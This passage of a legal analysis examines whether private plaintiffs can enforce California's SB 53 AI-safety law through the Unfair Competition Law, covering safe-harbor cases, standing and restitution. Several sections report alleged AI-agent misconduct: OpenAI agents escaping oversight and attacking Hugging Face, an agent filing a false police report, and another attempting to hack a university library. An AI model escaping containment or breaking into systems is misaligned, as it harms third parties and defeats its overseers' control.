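|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Privacy Protection Act | Privacy policy | Yes, but a breach must be knowing and willful, or negligent and material | None | None |
| Supply Chains Act | Efforts against slavery and trafficking | None | Injunction sought by the Attorney General | Preserves remedies for violations of other laws |
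| SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Yes, for large developers | None, though only the Attorney General can recover civil penalties | Preserves rights and remedies under existing law |

SB 53 resembles the privacy act on the features that matter most to a UCL plaintiff. Both require companies to follow their own documents, and neither has an exclusive-remedy clause. The developer's best reply is that courts have more reason to let plaintiffs enforce the privacy act through the UCL, because that act has no enforcement system, while SB 53 has penalties for large developers.

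#### *Barber v. Nestlé*

Consumers have tried to use the UCL to get more information about forced labor than the Supply Chains Act requires. In *Barber v. Nestlé USA, Inc.* (Central District of California, 2015), buyers of Fancy Feast cat food sued because some of its seafood probably came from fishing boats in Southeast Asia that used forced labor. They wanted Nestlé to disclose this to customers at the point of sale. They did not allege that Nestlé had violated the Supply Chains Act.

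Judge Cormac Carney dismissed the case under the safe-harbor doctrine. In his view, the Legislature had considered how much companies should tell consumers about forced labor and had settled on the website disclosures, so a court that ordered a warning at the point of sale would be second-guessing that choice. He relied on a legislative analysis, according to which the bill required companies only to post specified information and left them free to do nothing about trafficking.

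The plaintiffs objected that the act never permitted companies to hide forced labor. That objection is reasonable under the main test in *Cel-Tech*, but Judge Carney relied on the looser formula in the same opinion.

The judge saw no reason why a safe harbor would protect false statements, so he considered whether eight statements in Nestlé's online documents, which the plaintiffs had pointed to at the hearing, were misleading. One was a rule that suppliers must "under no circumstances" use forced labor. He concluded that the statements weren't misleading, because the documents as a whole presented the rules as goals and anticipated that some suppliers would fall short.

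A court might read an AI developer's framework the same way if it describes what the company "aims" to do, and a suit over those aims could fail. But Nestlé had no legal duty to follow its supplier code, so the court only had to decide whether the code misled consumers. SB 53 requires a large AI developer to comply with its framework, even if every reader understands that companies sometimes fail.

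#### *Hodsdon v. Mars*

Three years later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar claim about chocolate in *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc.* (2018). Robert Hodsdon argued that Mars should have disclosed on its labels that child or slave labor might have helped produce its cocoa. Mars already described its efforts against such labor on its website, as the Supply Chains Act required, and Hodsdon did not accuse it of making false statements.

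The court ruled for Mars, but not for the reason given in *Barber*. It held that Mars had no duty to put the information on its labels, because the labor practices were not a physical defect affecting the chocolate's central function and did not make the product unsafe. Hodsdon's unlawful-prong claim failed because it depended on a violation of the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, and Mars had not violated that act. The following month, the Ninth Circuit (2018) rejected an unlawful-prong claim in a companion case against Mars on the same ground.

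Faegre Drinker's *No duty to disclose labor issues on product labels* notes that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the Supply Chains Act creates a safe harbor. In discussing the unfair prong, the court said only that mandatory labels "could arguably impinge on" the act. *Barber* therefore remains a trial judge's interpretation, which other courts can reject.

The claim in *Hodsdon* failed because the company had no duty to disclose. The Ninth Circuit repeated the California rule that a company can be liable for omitting "a fact the defendant was obliged to disclose". SB 53 does require large developers to disclose something: a summary, in a transparency report, of their assessments of catastrophic risk. If a developer leaves the summary out, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the risk affects the chatbot's central function, because the omission itself breaks the law.

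### *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System*

The strongest authority against demands for extra disclosure is the California Supreme Court's *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System, LP* (2024). A San Jose hospital charged Taylor Capito an "evaluation and management services" fee for each of two emergency room visits. Hospitals must publish such fees online in a price list called a chargemaster. They must also post a notice in the emergency department explaining how to find the list, according to At the Lectern's *Statutes negate fuller hospital duty to disclose prices* (2024).

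Capito accepted that the hospital had followed all of these rules, and she did not claim that the fees were excessive. She argued that the hospital violated the UCL and the Consumers Legal Remedies Act by failing to also warn patients about the fees before treating them, for example with signs in the emergency room or during registration.

The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that hospitals have no duty under either law to disclose these fees "beyond what is required by the statutory and regulatory scheme" (*Supreme Court Minutes*, 2024). It also disapproved two Court of Appeal decisions, *Torres* and *Naranjo*, to the extent they conflicted with its ruling. Unlike *Barber*, the decision binds every California court.

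Justice Liu wrote the opinion. He had joined Justice Werdegar's concurrence in *Zhang*, where she argued that only a statute forbidding private suits should block a UCL claim, and he had dissented in *Loeffler*. So a judge can take a broad view of which violations can support a UCL claim and still refuse to use the UCL to add duties to a detailed disclosure law.

A developer will cite *Capito* in any SB 53 case, but the decision leaves the central question open. Capito alleged no violation of the disclosure rules, so the justices did not have to decide whether a patient could base a UCL claim on one. If the hospital had left the fee off its price list, the case would have been much closer to a suit over a missing transparency report.

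### Sorting claims about SB 53

If a developer releases a new frontier model without a transparency report, a UCL plaintiff can rely on an actual violation, because SB 53 requires the report. If the developer publishes a complete report on its website and the plaintiff argues that it should also have displayed a warning in the chat window, the claim looks like *Capito*. So does a demand that developers publish their reports of critical safety incidents, since legislators chose to have those reports go confidentially to the state.

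The classification can depend on what the developer wrote in its framework. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, so a plaintiff can't use the UCL to restore it for every developer. *Barber* would be a good precedent for the defense against such a claim. But if a developer promises in its framework to get an outside audit before each major release, skipping the audit breaches its duty to comply with the framework. A plaintiff who sues over that breach is asking the court to enforce a requirement that the Legislature did adopt.

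Claims that a framework is too weak will usually fail. A plaintiff might argue that a developer should treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of hacking ability than its framework specifies. But SB 53 requires the developer to describe its thresholds and doesn't set them. The Assembly committee's statement that the bill imposes no particular standards would help the developer, much as the legislative analysis of the Supply Chains Act helped Nestlé. A framework that omits thresholds is different, because thresholds are among the ten subjects it must address.

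The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers involves both kinds of argument. OpenAI could describe a complaint about the tiers alone as a demand for extra disclosure. But a missing summary of a loss-of-control assessment would violate SB 53 itself, so a plaintiff should lead with the summary and use the tiers mainly as evidence of what OpenAI was supposed to assess.

Because of SB 53's savings clause, a developer can't defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that it complied with the act. *Barber* and *Capito* would matter more if the plaintiff asked the court to create a disclosure duty from the UCL alone.

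Developers outside SB 53 have an even weaker claim to its protection. In *Barber*, the Central District of California discussed a case in which U-Haul tried to rely on a statute about renting passenger vehicles but got no safe harbor, because the statute did not cover its rental trucks. By the same reasoning, a company whose model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train can't use SB 53 to defend a misleading safety claim. The plaintiff would still have to find another law that the company broke.

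## Who has lost money or property because of a breach?

Under section 17204 of the UCL, a private plaintiff can sue over an SB 53 violation only if they suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property as a result of the violation. Most people who worry about AI safety would fail that test. The plaintiffs most likely to pass are customers who chose a product because of the developer's safety commitments, and companies whose computers the developer's AI agents broke into. Some nonprofits could also pass if the violation forced them to take staff off other work.

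### Proposition 64's two requirements

According to the findings in Proposition 64, the 2004 measure that created this test, some private lawyers filed UCL lawsuits to generate fees, for clients who had never used the defendant's product, seen its advertising or dealt with the defendant in any other way. Supporters of the measure called these "shakedown lawsuits".

*Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011) (Werdegar, J.) is the California Supreme Court's main interpretation of the new wording. Under it, the plaintiff must have suffered an economic injury caused by the practice at issue.

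The phrase "injury in fact" comes from federal constitutional law, where it means harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. Federal plaintiffs can rely on noneconomic harms, such as losing the chance to watch whales, but UCL plaintiffs can't. Werdegar wrote that even an "identifiable trifle" of economic loss is enough for standing, and that the plaintiff doesn't need to put a figure on it.

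### The "Made in U.S.A." locks

James Benson sued the lock maker Kwikset in 2000 for labeling locksets "Made in U.S.A." when some contained screws or pins made in Taiwan or parts assembled in Mexico. He won an injunction, but the trial judge refused to order refunds for consumers. While the case was on appeal, voters passed Proposition 64, whose backers had listed Benson's lawsuit on their website as an example of a shakedown.

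Benson now had to show a loss of his own. He and three other buyers alleged that they had read the labels, believed them, and would not have bought the locks otherwise. The Court of Appeal ruled that they had lost nothing, because they had received the working locks they paid for.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two. A buyer who would have refused a product without its false label has paid more than the product is worth to them, and the court held that this difference is an economic injury even if the product works perfectly. Werdegar listed four ways in which a plaintiff can suffer one, and added that there are others:

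1. They pay more, or receive less, in a transaction than they otherwise would have.
2. Property they own, or will own, loses value.
3. They lose money or property to which they have a legal claim.
4. They have to pay for a transaction that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

The *Kwikset* reasoning covers claims about how a company makes a product, so it suits SB 53. Werdegar gave the examples of kosher meat, conflict-free diamonds and union-made goods, which buyers who don't care how they were made might not be able to tell from the alternatives. A safety framework describes how a developer tests and secures its models. A chatbot may answer questions just as well if the developer skipped the tests, but a customer who cared about the testing didn't get what they paid for.

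Whether a statement matters to reasonable buyers is usually a question of fact, so a developer would seldom end a case at the start by arguing that no reasonable customer picks a chatbot for its bioweapons testing. Werdegar also took California's statute against false "Made in U.S.A." labels as evidence that reasonable people care about such labels. A plaintiff could use SB 53's ban on false safety statements in the same way, although the Legislature seems to have been thinking more of public safety than of shoppers.

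Justice Chin, joined by Justice Corrigan, dissented. He would have required a measurable loss, such as a higher price for the mislabeled locks. Most chatbot subscribers would fail that test, because a developer charges the same monthly fee whether or not it follows its framework. The majority answered that where competitors charge similar prices, Chin's rule would prevent consumers from suing over lies that companies tell to win market share.

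The court also rejected the idea that only people eligible for restitution have standing. A plaintiff whose property lost value can seek an injunction even if the defendant gained nothing from the loss. That helps victims of an AI-driven attack, because the developer usually doesn't end up with their money.

### When the plaintiff must have relied on a statement

A plaintiff must show an economic injury and that the violation caused it. When the violation is a misstatement, the plaintiff must also have relied on the statement.

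That rule comes from the California Supreme Court's *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a class action by smokers over misleading cigarette advertising. The court held that the named plaintiffs must have actually relied on the deception, though the deception need not have been the only or decisive reason they bought cigarettes. They also did not have to identify particular advertisements with "an unrealistic degree of specificity", according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Brown v. American Tobacco Company (In Re Tobacco II Cases)*. Other class members did not have to prove standing.

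*Tobacco II* was a fraud case, but in *Durell v. Sharp Healthcare* (2010) a California Court of Appeal extended its reliance requirement to claims under the unlawful prong when the underlying violation consists of misrepresentation and deception. Durell's claim failed because he had not alleged that he relied on the hospital operator's statements about its rates. The same year, in *Hale v. Sharp Healthcare*, another patient's claim survived because her complaint supported an inference that she had relied on Sharp's promise to charge "regular rates".

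In *Kwikset*, the Supreme Court cited *Durell* with approval and applied the reliance rule to the lock buyers' unlawful-prong claim. But it did not decide what a plaintiff must show when the unlawful practice isn't deceptive.

So SB 53 plaintiffs must prove different things depending on the duty they cite. Someone who sues over a false statement about catastrophic risk must have relied on it. But the statute forbids a developer from breaking its framework whether or not that deceives anyone. If a developer turns off monitoring that its framework requires and its agents then damage a company's servers, the company shouldn't have to show that anyone there had read the framework.

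A subscriber whose only loss is a fee they paid because they trusted the developer would probably have to prove reliance, whichever part of SB 53 the complaint cites. This includes the duty to follow the framework, because a breach of that duty cost the subscriber money only through their trust in the developer.

The plaintiff must show that they would have kept their money or property if the developer had obeyed the law. If a developer failed to publish a transparency report, for example, the plaintiff would have to show that they would have learned what was in it and acted differently.

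### Customers

A subscriber who read the framework and chose the developer because of it is in much the same position as the lock buyers. If the framework committed the developer to testing every model for hacking ability before release, for example, the subscriber would allege that they read that commitment, that the developer skipped the test, and that they would not have subscribed, or would have paid less, had they known.

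This is hard to prove because few people read safety frameworks, and in discovery the developer could ask for the subscriber's browsing history and emails. A subscriber who had written to a friend that they were switching chatbots because of a company's safety testing would have unusually good evidence.

Whether a subscriber lost money also depends on when they paid. If the developer followed its framework until June, a subscriber who paid in January got what they expected. Their July renewal could count as a loss if they still believed that the developer was keeping its commitments. They can't claim to have relied on those commitments for any payment they made after learning of the breach.

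An activist therefore can't gain standing by subscribing to a chatbot in order to sue. Werdegar cited *Buckland v. Threshold Enterprises* (2007), in which a buyer lacked standing after buying a product to sue over suspected mislabeling. Someone who uses only the free version has paid no fee and would need some other economic loss.

A subscriber who never read the framework has a much weaker claim. They might have relied on another safety statement that SB 53 forbids, such as an executive's false claim in an interview that outside experts had tested the product. Otherwise, they could argue that the developer shouldn't have taken their money for a model it had no right to offer without a transparency report. But if the developer had obeyed the law, it would have charged the same fee and published a report that the subscriber would not have read.

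Alarming information may be an exception. If the missing report would have revealed that a model had helped testers design a weapon, newspapers would probably have covered it, and the subscriber might have canceled. This is plausible, but the plaintiff would have to prove each step. A subscriber who didn't read the framework may do better as an unnamed member of a class action led by somebody who did.

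Business customers often have better evidence. A hospital that buys access to a model may review the developer's safety documents, send the developer a questionnaire and record why it chose that developer. The UCL's definition of a "person" includes corporations and associations. A business may also have losses beyond its fees, such as the cost of an emergency audit or of moving to another model. These losses fit the fourth item on the *Kwikset* list.

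But a separate rule may bar some business customers from using the UCL. In *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007), a California Court of Appeal held that a corporate plaintiff could not use the UCL in a dispute over contracts that involved neither the general public nor individual consumers. That rule could bar a claim by a bank that negotiated its own contract with an AI developer. It is less likely to bar a claim by a small business that accepted the same online terms as everyone else.

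### Companies whose systems an AI agent entered

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, could probably show an economic injury easily. A company in its position has to find out what the intruders did, replace stolen credentials and repair its systems, and it may lose business in the meantime. *Kwikset* cites an earlier case in which vandalism of the plaintiff's home and car was enough to show economic injury.

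Hugging Face would not have to be OpenAI's customer. In Proposition 64's findings, voters criticized suits by plaintiffs who had no business dealings with the defendant, but section 17204 doesn't require such dealings. Justice Evans settled that point, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* (2023). The findings explain why voters limited standing, but they don't add limits of their own.

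Hugging Face would then have to connect its loss to a violation of SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. If those policies were part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, Hugging Face could argue that following them would have prevented the attack, or stopped it before it had run for two and a half days.

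Not every violation would help a plaintiff show causation. If a developer misses the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, for instance, that failure can't have caused the original break-in. A second victim might claim that a timely report would have protected it, but these reports are confidential, so the victim would have to show that officials would have acted on the information.

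A company that buys extra security because it fears AI agents, but hasn't been attacked, has a weaker claim. The Attorney General argues in his complaint that businesses should not have to bear such costs. But under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), people can't gain standing by spending money to guard against hypothetical future harm. Because Proposition 64 uses the federal requirement of injury in fact, a developer could cite *Clapper* in a UCL case. The company's claim would be stronger if it had found evidence that an agent was already probing its network.

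### Competitors

A developer might spend millions of dollars following its framework while a competitor ignores its own. Those costs don't give the developer standing, because SB 53 required it to spend the money whatever its competitor did.

A company suing a competitor needs to show that it lost something, such as a sale, because of the competitor's violation. If the competitor skipped required tests, released its model a month early and won a contract that both companies had bid for, the losing bidder has a good claim to an economic injury. A California Court of Appeal accepted a similar theory in *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013). A lawyer alleged that he had lost business to an unlicensed competitor and had been forced to cut his prices and spend more on advertising, and the court held that this was enough at the pleading stage.

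Even Chin, who wanted a stricter test, wrote in his *Kwikset* dissent that honest lock makers could sue over lost sales and profits. Competitors' standing may therefore be the least controversial in principle.

A competitor's claim can still fail on causation. In *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), a licensed bail agency sued a company that processed cash bail payments without a bail license. The Court of Appeal found that any customers the agency lost had left because the Legislature allowed people to pay bail in cash, not because the company was unlicensed. The agency also could not rely on the cost of investigating its competitor, because it had spent that money to gather evidence for the lawsuit. An AI developer that loses customers to a better or cheaper model would have the same causation problem unless it could trace the loss to the violation.

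Relying on the ban on false statements is also risky for a competitor. The people deceived by a false safety claim are usually customers, and federal trial judges in California have disagreed about whether a competitor can sue because its customers were deceived or must have been deceived itself. A claim based on the duty to comply with a framework avoids much of that problem.

### Shareholders

If a newspaper reveals that a developer ignored its framework and the developer's share price falls by a fifth, its shareholders have lost money. But under section 22757.16 of SB 53, lost equity value doesn't count as property damage.

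The exclusion in section 22757.16 applies only for the purposes of its own chapter, such as deciding whether a risk is catastrophic. A developer would argue that it also prevents shareholders from claiming to have "lost money or property", but that standing requirement is in a different chapter, the UCL, and voters adopted it 21 years before SB 53. A shareholder would use SB 53 only to show that the developer acted unlawfully, and the UCL would determine whether the shareholder could sue.

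Under the UCL, shares are property, and a fall in their value resembles the second item on the *Kwikset* list. Werdegar cited *Overstock.com v. Gradient Analytics* (2007), in which a company had standing because it alleged that false statements had reduced its assets and market capitalization. The plaintiff was the company, not an investor, but the case shows that lost equity value can count.

A developer could reply that section 22757.16 shows the Legislature did not write SB 53 to protect investors. That is probably true, but section 17204 doesn't require the plaintiff to belong to the group the borrowed law protects.

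Shareholders face bigger obstacles than section 22757.16. In *Bowen v. Ziasun Technologies* (2004), a California Court of Appeal held that the UCL does not apply to securities transactions. The court in *Overstock* read that decision narrowly, but *Bowen* remains a serious problem for someone who bought shares because of a false safety statement. When a company's misconduct reduces its own value, the claim also usually belongs to the company. Investors generally have a better remedy in securities law, which allows damages.

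### Injured people and people at risk

Physical injury, however severe, is not a loss of money or property. A person hurt in an AI-assisted attack would have to base standing on the injury's financial consequences, such as medical bills or lost wages. Medical bills should be enough, because they fit Werdegar's description of a payment that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

Causation would be harder to prove, especially if a criminal used the model in the attack. Defendants in injury cases often argue that another person's crime broke the chain of causation. Evans doubted that section 17204 contains the causation test from negligence law, but did not decide the question. Even under that test, an intervening act doesn't break the chain if the defendant should have foreseen it. A developer whose framework discusses the risk that criminals will misuse its models would struggle to call such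 misuse unforeseeable. The injured person would still have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, if the developer had followed its framework. Most injured people would do better with a negligence claim, since the UCL offers no damages.

People who have only been exposed to a risk have no standing. If a developer skips its tests and releases a dangerous model that harms nobody, millions of people may have been less safe for a time without losing money or property. An individual who spent evenings worrying or writing to legislators has no standing either. The court in *California Medical Association* accepted lost staff time as an economic injury for organizations, but expressly declined to address individuals.

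The best time to enforce a safety framework is before anyone gets hurt, but at that point the general public has not lost money or property and so can't sue. This is a large gap for a law about catastrophic risk. Only customers, competitors, nonprofits and public prosecutors are likely to be able to act that early.

### When an organization's staff time counts

The California Medical Association, a doctors' group, sued the insurer Aetna over a policy intended to reduce referrals to doctors outside its network. Aetna had warned some doctors that it might end their contracts, and had ended the contracts of others. The association argued that the policy interfered with medical judgment and broke several state laws.

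The association could not rely on its members' losses. The California Supreme Court had held, in an earlier case about transit unions, that Proposition 64 requires an organization to have an economic injury of its own. So the association pointed to its staff's time. Its general counsel estimated that employees had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. They investigated it, wrote a three-page guide for doctors, spoke to Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked two state regulators to step in.

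Aetna replied that these employees were salaried and would have been paid anyway, and that the association had chosen to oppose the policy. The lower courts ruled for Aetna. The Attorney General and several city attorneys then supported the association, while the US Chamber of Commerce supported Aetna. The Supreme Court reversed in 2023.

Evans reasoned that an organization's staff time is limited, so if employees have to drop useful projects to deal with an unlawful practice, the organization loses the value of that work. The diversion of staff time was also a foreseeable result of Aetna's policy, since doctors were bound to ask their association for help.

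The time counts only if the organization spent it to further "a bona fide, preexisting mission" that the practice threatened. Time spent on the UCL lawsuit, or on preparing it, doesn't count, because otherwise any group could create an injury by suing. The association had begun its work about two years before it went to court, so it could show fairly easily that the work was separate from the lawsuit.

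Aetna warned that someone could form a group called "Californians for Fair Competition", do a little advocacy and then sue anyone. Evans answered that such a group would struggle to show that it had a real mission or had taken staff off other work. A lawyer who founded "Californians for SB 53 Compliance" next year and sued a month later would have the same difficulty.

An established AI watchdog could have a much stronger case for standing. The Midas Project, which has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, might be able to show that its staff abandoned other projects to examine the missing assessments. Staff time spent asking public officials to act can count as well. Evans relied on a 2015 case in which an animal welfare group had standing after its staff spent months urging officials in Napa to enforce California's foie gras ban against a restaurant.

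A year after the *Aetna* decision, the US Supreme Court made this kind of standing harder to establish in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups that opposed abortion challenged the rules on the drug mifepristone and claimed standing partly because they had spent money on studies and public petitions. The justices unanimously held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against the defendant's action. They distinguished *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), on which Evans had relied, because the defendant there had given false information to a housing charity's employees, which directly disrupted its counseling service.

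The *Aetna* decision still binds California's lower courts, although a developer would argue that the UCL's injury requirement should now follow the stricter federal rule because Proposition 64 adopted the federal concept of injury. The facts of *Aetna* included a good deal of advocacy, so unless the California Supreme Court reconsiders the decision, an organization is better off filing an SB 53 case in state court if it can.

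The safest plaintiff would satisfy both rules. An example is a nonprofit that publishes safety comparisons of AI models, using the risk assessment summaries that developers must include in their transparency reports. If a developer left out its summary and the nonprofit had to pull two researchers off another project to run its own tests, the omission would have disrupted the nonprofit's ordinary service. That disruption is closer to the injury in *Havens* than to resources spent campaigning against a policy the organization dislikes.

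### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed a UCL case in San Francisco Superior Court that will depend partly on these rules. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the attack on Hugging Face and alleges that AI companies were investigating thousands of similar incidents. The nonprofit plaintiffs say that in one incident an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in another an agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. They also quote warnings by the companies' leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly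 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

The plaintiffs challenge five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI as capable as humans, or a superintelligence that surpasses them;
- deploying advanced models despite the risk of a catastrophe;
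- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that the companies may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits appear to borrow mainly from public nuisance law. Bot Mutiny reports that they call the conduct a public nuisance. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computers. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance in similar terms.

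It is unclear whether the nonprofits also rely on SB 53. The opening pages of their complaint don't mention it, and neither do the published accounts of the case. SB 53 would be a poor basis for most of what they want, because it doesn't bar a company from developing superintelligence or letting a model improve itself, so long as the company follows its framework and makes the required disclosures. The allegations about hacking and escapes fit SB 53 better, because a developer that allowed either may have departed from its framework.

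The plaintiffs want an injunction against developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and against letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into such systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). No defendant had responded in court by the day after the suit was filed, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

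To establish standing, the nonprofits allege that advances in AI forced them to redirect resources from planned activities to addressing threats from the defendants' systems, Dino reports. This theory succeeded against Aetna and should give them a reasonable chance of surviving an early motion to dismiss. They will eventually need evidence of which projects they dropped and when, and of why their work on the threats was separate from preparing the lawsuit. That separation could be difficult to prove if most of the work came after the attack on Hugging Face, which happened only four months before they sued.

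The defendants will probably say that the groups are simply campaigning against a technology they oppose. The medical association had a more specific complaint, because Aetna was threatening doctors it existed to serve. Public Citizen has a long record of consumer advocacy, which helps show a genuine mission. If the Alliance for Secure AI's staff already worked on AI risks, the group must explain what other work they had to give up.

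The case can continue if any of the four plaintiffs has standing. A ruling on this question would help nonprofits considering a suit over SB 53, because section 17204 applies the same standing test whichever law the defendant is accused of violating.

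## What money could a court order a developer to return?

A court could order an AI developer to refund part of what its customers paid if the customers prove how much less the service was worth because of the violation. That is hard to prove, and plaintiffs have lost on this point even after showing that a company deceived them. The UCL doesn't compensate people for other losses. A company that cleaned up after an AI agent's attack, a competitor that lost a contract and a nonprofit that diverted its staff might all have standing, but none would get any money.

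### Why there are no damages

The UCL doesn't allow damages. The California Supreme Court relied partly on that rule in *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992), when it ruled that a bank's insurer didn't have to cover the bank's $500,000 class action settlement as "damages". The bank had lent people money to pay for car insurance, at interest rates above 126%. Insurance agents arranged the loans, and many borrowers didn't know they had one until the bank sent them a notice.

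Section 17203 authorizes courts to "restore" money and doesn't mention compensation. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court also gave a practical reason, adopted from an earlier appellate decision, for excluding damages. Legislators wanted a streamlined way to stop unfair practices, and damages claims would require judges to resolve much more complicated questions. For example, if an AI agent carried out a cyberattack on a hospital, a judge might have to decide how much of the hospital's lost revenue was due to the attack and how much to its own outdated software.

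In return, the UCL makes liability easier to establish. A plaintiff normally doesn't have to show that the developer intended to hurt anyone, or even that it was careless.

### What counts as restitution

In *Kraus v. Trinity Management Services, Inc.* (2000), a case about a San Francisco landlord that charged each new tenant a $100 nonrefundable fee, the California Supreme Court distinguished restitution from disgorgement. Disgorgement is broader and can make a defendant give up all its profits from a practice, whoever the money came from.

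The trial judge had ordered the landlord's companies to give up almost $900,000 and to put whatever they could not return to tenants into a fund for tenants' legal rights. The Supreme Court held that the UCL did not authorize such a fund because the case was not a class action. California law allows these funds in class actions, so if a developer's customers brought a class action, any refunds they never claimed might go into one.

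*Cortez*, decided the same day, shows that restitution can include money the plaintiff never held. Rosalba Cortez had worked factory shifts of ten hours or more without overtime pay. Her employer argued that unpaid wages were damages, but the court held that she already owned the wages she had earned. Few SB 53 violations would involve a debt like that, because the developer would have to owe the plaintiff a definite sum, and causing a loss would not be enough.

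A judge doesn't have to order restitution just because a developer broke the law. The court in *Cortez* required judges to consider fairness to both sides, although fairness can't defeat a UCL claim entirely. A developer that made an honest mistake about an ambiguous framework might therefore ask to return less money. Justice Werdegar warned in a concurrence that good faith should not usually reduce restitution, because the company would still keep money it got by breaking the law.

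### Why a competitor can't recover lost profits

In the mid-1990s, South Korea wanted to buy a military radar system. Korea Supply Company represented a Canadian bidder, MacDonald Dettwiler, and expected a commission of more than $30 million if the bid succeeded. South Korea chose an American company, Loral, even though the Canadian bid was about $50 million lower and Korean officials had judged the Canadian equipment far superior. Korea Supply alleged that Loral and its agent had won the contract with bribes and sexual favors. It sued Loral's successor, Lockheed Martin, under the UCL, using the federal law against foreign bribery as the predicate statute.

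In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to award Korea Supply the profits Lockheed had made from its sale to South Korea. Lockheed had received that money from South Korea, not from Korea Supply. Korea Supply did not own its hoped-for commission the way Cortez owned her wages, because it would have earned the commission only if its client had won the contract. The court also worried that if one disappointed business could claim Lockheed's profits, any number of others could claim the same money, leaving little for South Korea, the direct victim.

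A developer that lost a contract because a competitor skipped required safety tests would have the same problem. It might have standing because of the lost sale, but the customer paid the competitor, and the developer had only hoped to get the money. Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes a similar ruling against an optometrist who accused a chain of breaking professional rules and taking his market share. The court treated his lost profits as damages rather than restitution.

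The decision also prevents a plaintiff from claiming what the developer saved. If a company avoided $5 million in testing costs by ignoring its framework, its customers can't demand the $5 million, because they never paid the company that money for tests. They can seek only the amount the violation caused them to overpay in fees.

The justices did let Korea Supply pursue a claim for interference with its business prospects, which allows damages. The company would have to prove that the defendants intended to disrupt its deal or knew that the disruption was substantially certain. A plaintiff might be able to prove this against an AI developer that broke its framework to win a particular contract, but not against one that was merely careless.

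### How much of the price can a customer recover?

Customers who received something useful usually can't get all their money back. The standard refund is what they paid minus the value of what they received. For a chatbot subscriber, that means estimating what the chatbot would have been worth if buyers had known about the violation.

#### Finding a comparable product

In the California Court of Appeal's *In re Vioxx Class Cases* (2009), patients alleged that Merck had hidden the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. They argued that Vioxx was worth no more than the cheaper generic naproxen and wanted the difference in price refunded.

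Merck showed that the comparison didn't hold for every patient. Its medical expert estimated that a quarter of his patients who tried naproxen could not tolerate it, and for some of them Vioxx was the better drug. The court upheld the refusal to certify a class because the value of Vioxx depended on the patient. It also held that plaintiffs who use another product's price to measure restitution must prove that the two products have comparable value.

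A subscriber would struggle to find a comparable chatbot. Suppose a developer that follows its framework charges $20 a month and one that ignores its framework charges $15. The cheaper chatbot may also be slower, worse at coding or less well known, so the $5 difference can't be treated as the price of safety compliance. If both charge $20, the comparison suggests that compliance has no effect on price.

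#### Ten weeks of trial and no refund

The most discouraging precedent for SB 53 plaintiffs is *In re Tobacco Cases II* (2015), a California Court of Appeal ruling in the litigation that produced the 2009 decision on reliance. After a trial of about ten weeks, the judge ordered no restitution, despite finding that Philip Morris had deceived smokers by implying that Marlboro Lights were less harmful than regular cigarettes. The company's executives admitted knowing that they were not.

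The smokers had based their figure on a survey in which an expert asked 652 people to choose among hypothetical cigarettes that differed in taste, price, health risk and packaging. He calculated from their choices that 40.8% of what smokers spent on light cigarettes was for the supposed health benefit. Californians in the class had spent $2.548 billion on Marlboro Lights, so the smokers' economist put restitution at $1.039 billion.

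The judge rejected the survey for many reasons. More than 28% of the participants appeared to prefer the most dangerous cigarettes, and more than 81% appeared to prefer higher prices. The plaintiffs' economist conceded an error that reduced the 40.8% to 22.8%. Trina Watton, who represented the class, had also kept buying Marlboro Lights for six years after learning the truth, which suggested they were still worth the price to her.

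On appeal, the plaintiffs argued that the judge could have ordered a full refund to deter future deception. The Court of Appeal agreed that price minus value isn't the only possible measure of restitution, but held that plaintiffs must prove that an alternative is appropriate. It also upheld an order requiring Watton to pay $764,552.73 of Philip Morris's litigation costs, and anyone who represents a class of chatbot users could face a similar order.

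Customers could make the same mistake in an SB 53 case. If they read about a developer's broken commitments and keep paying $20 a month, the developer will cite their renewals as evidence that they still thought the chatbot was worth $20.

#### What evidence would be good enough?

Federal trial judges have also rejected claims for lack of proof. In one case over unlawful food labels, Judge Koh found that a buyer had standing but denied restitution, according to Class Dismissed's *Judge Koh Tosses Restitution and Disgorgement Claims in Bumble Bee Class Action*. The buyer had proved what she spent on the company's products, but not what comparable products cost without the unlawful labels. The case resembles an SB 53 case because the seller had allegedly broken a disclosure rule and the product still worked.

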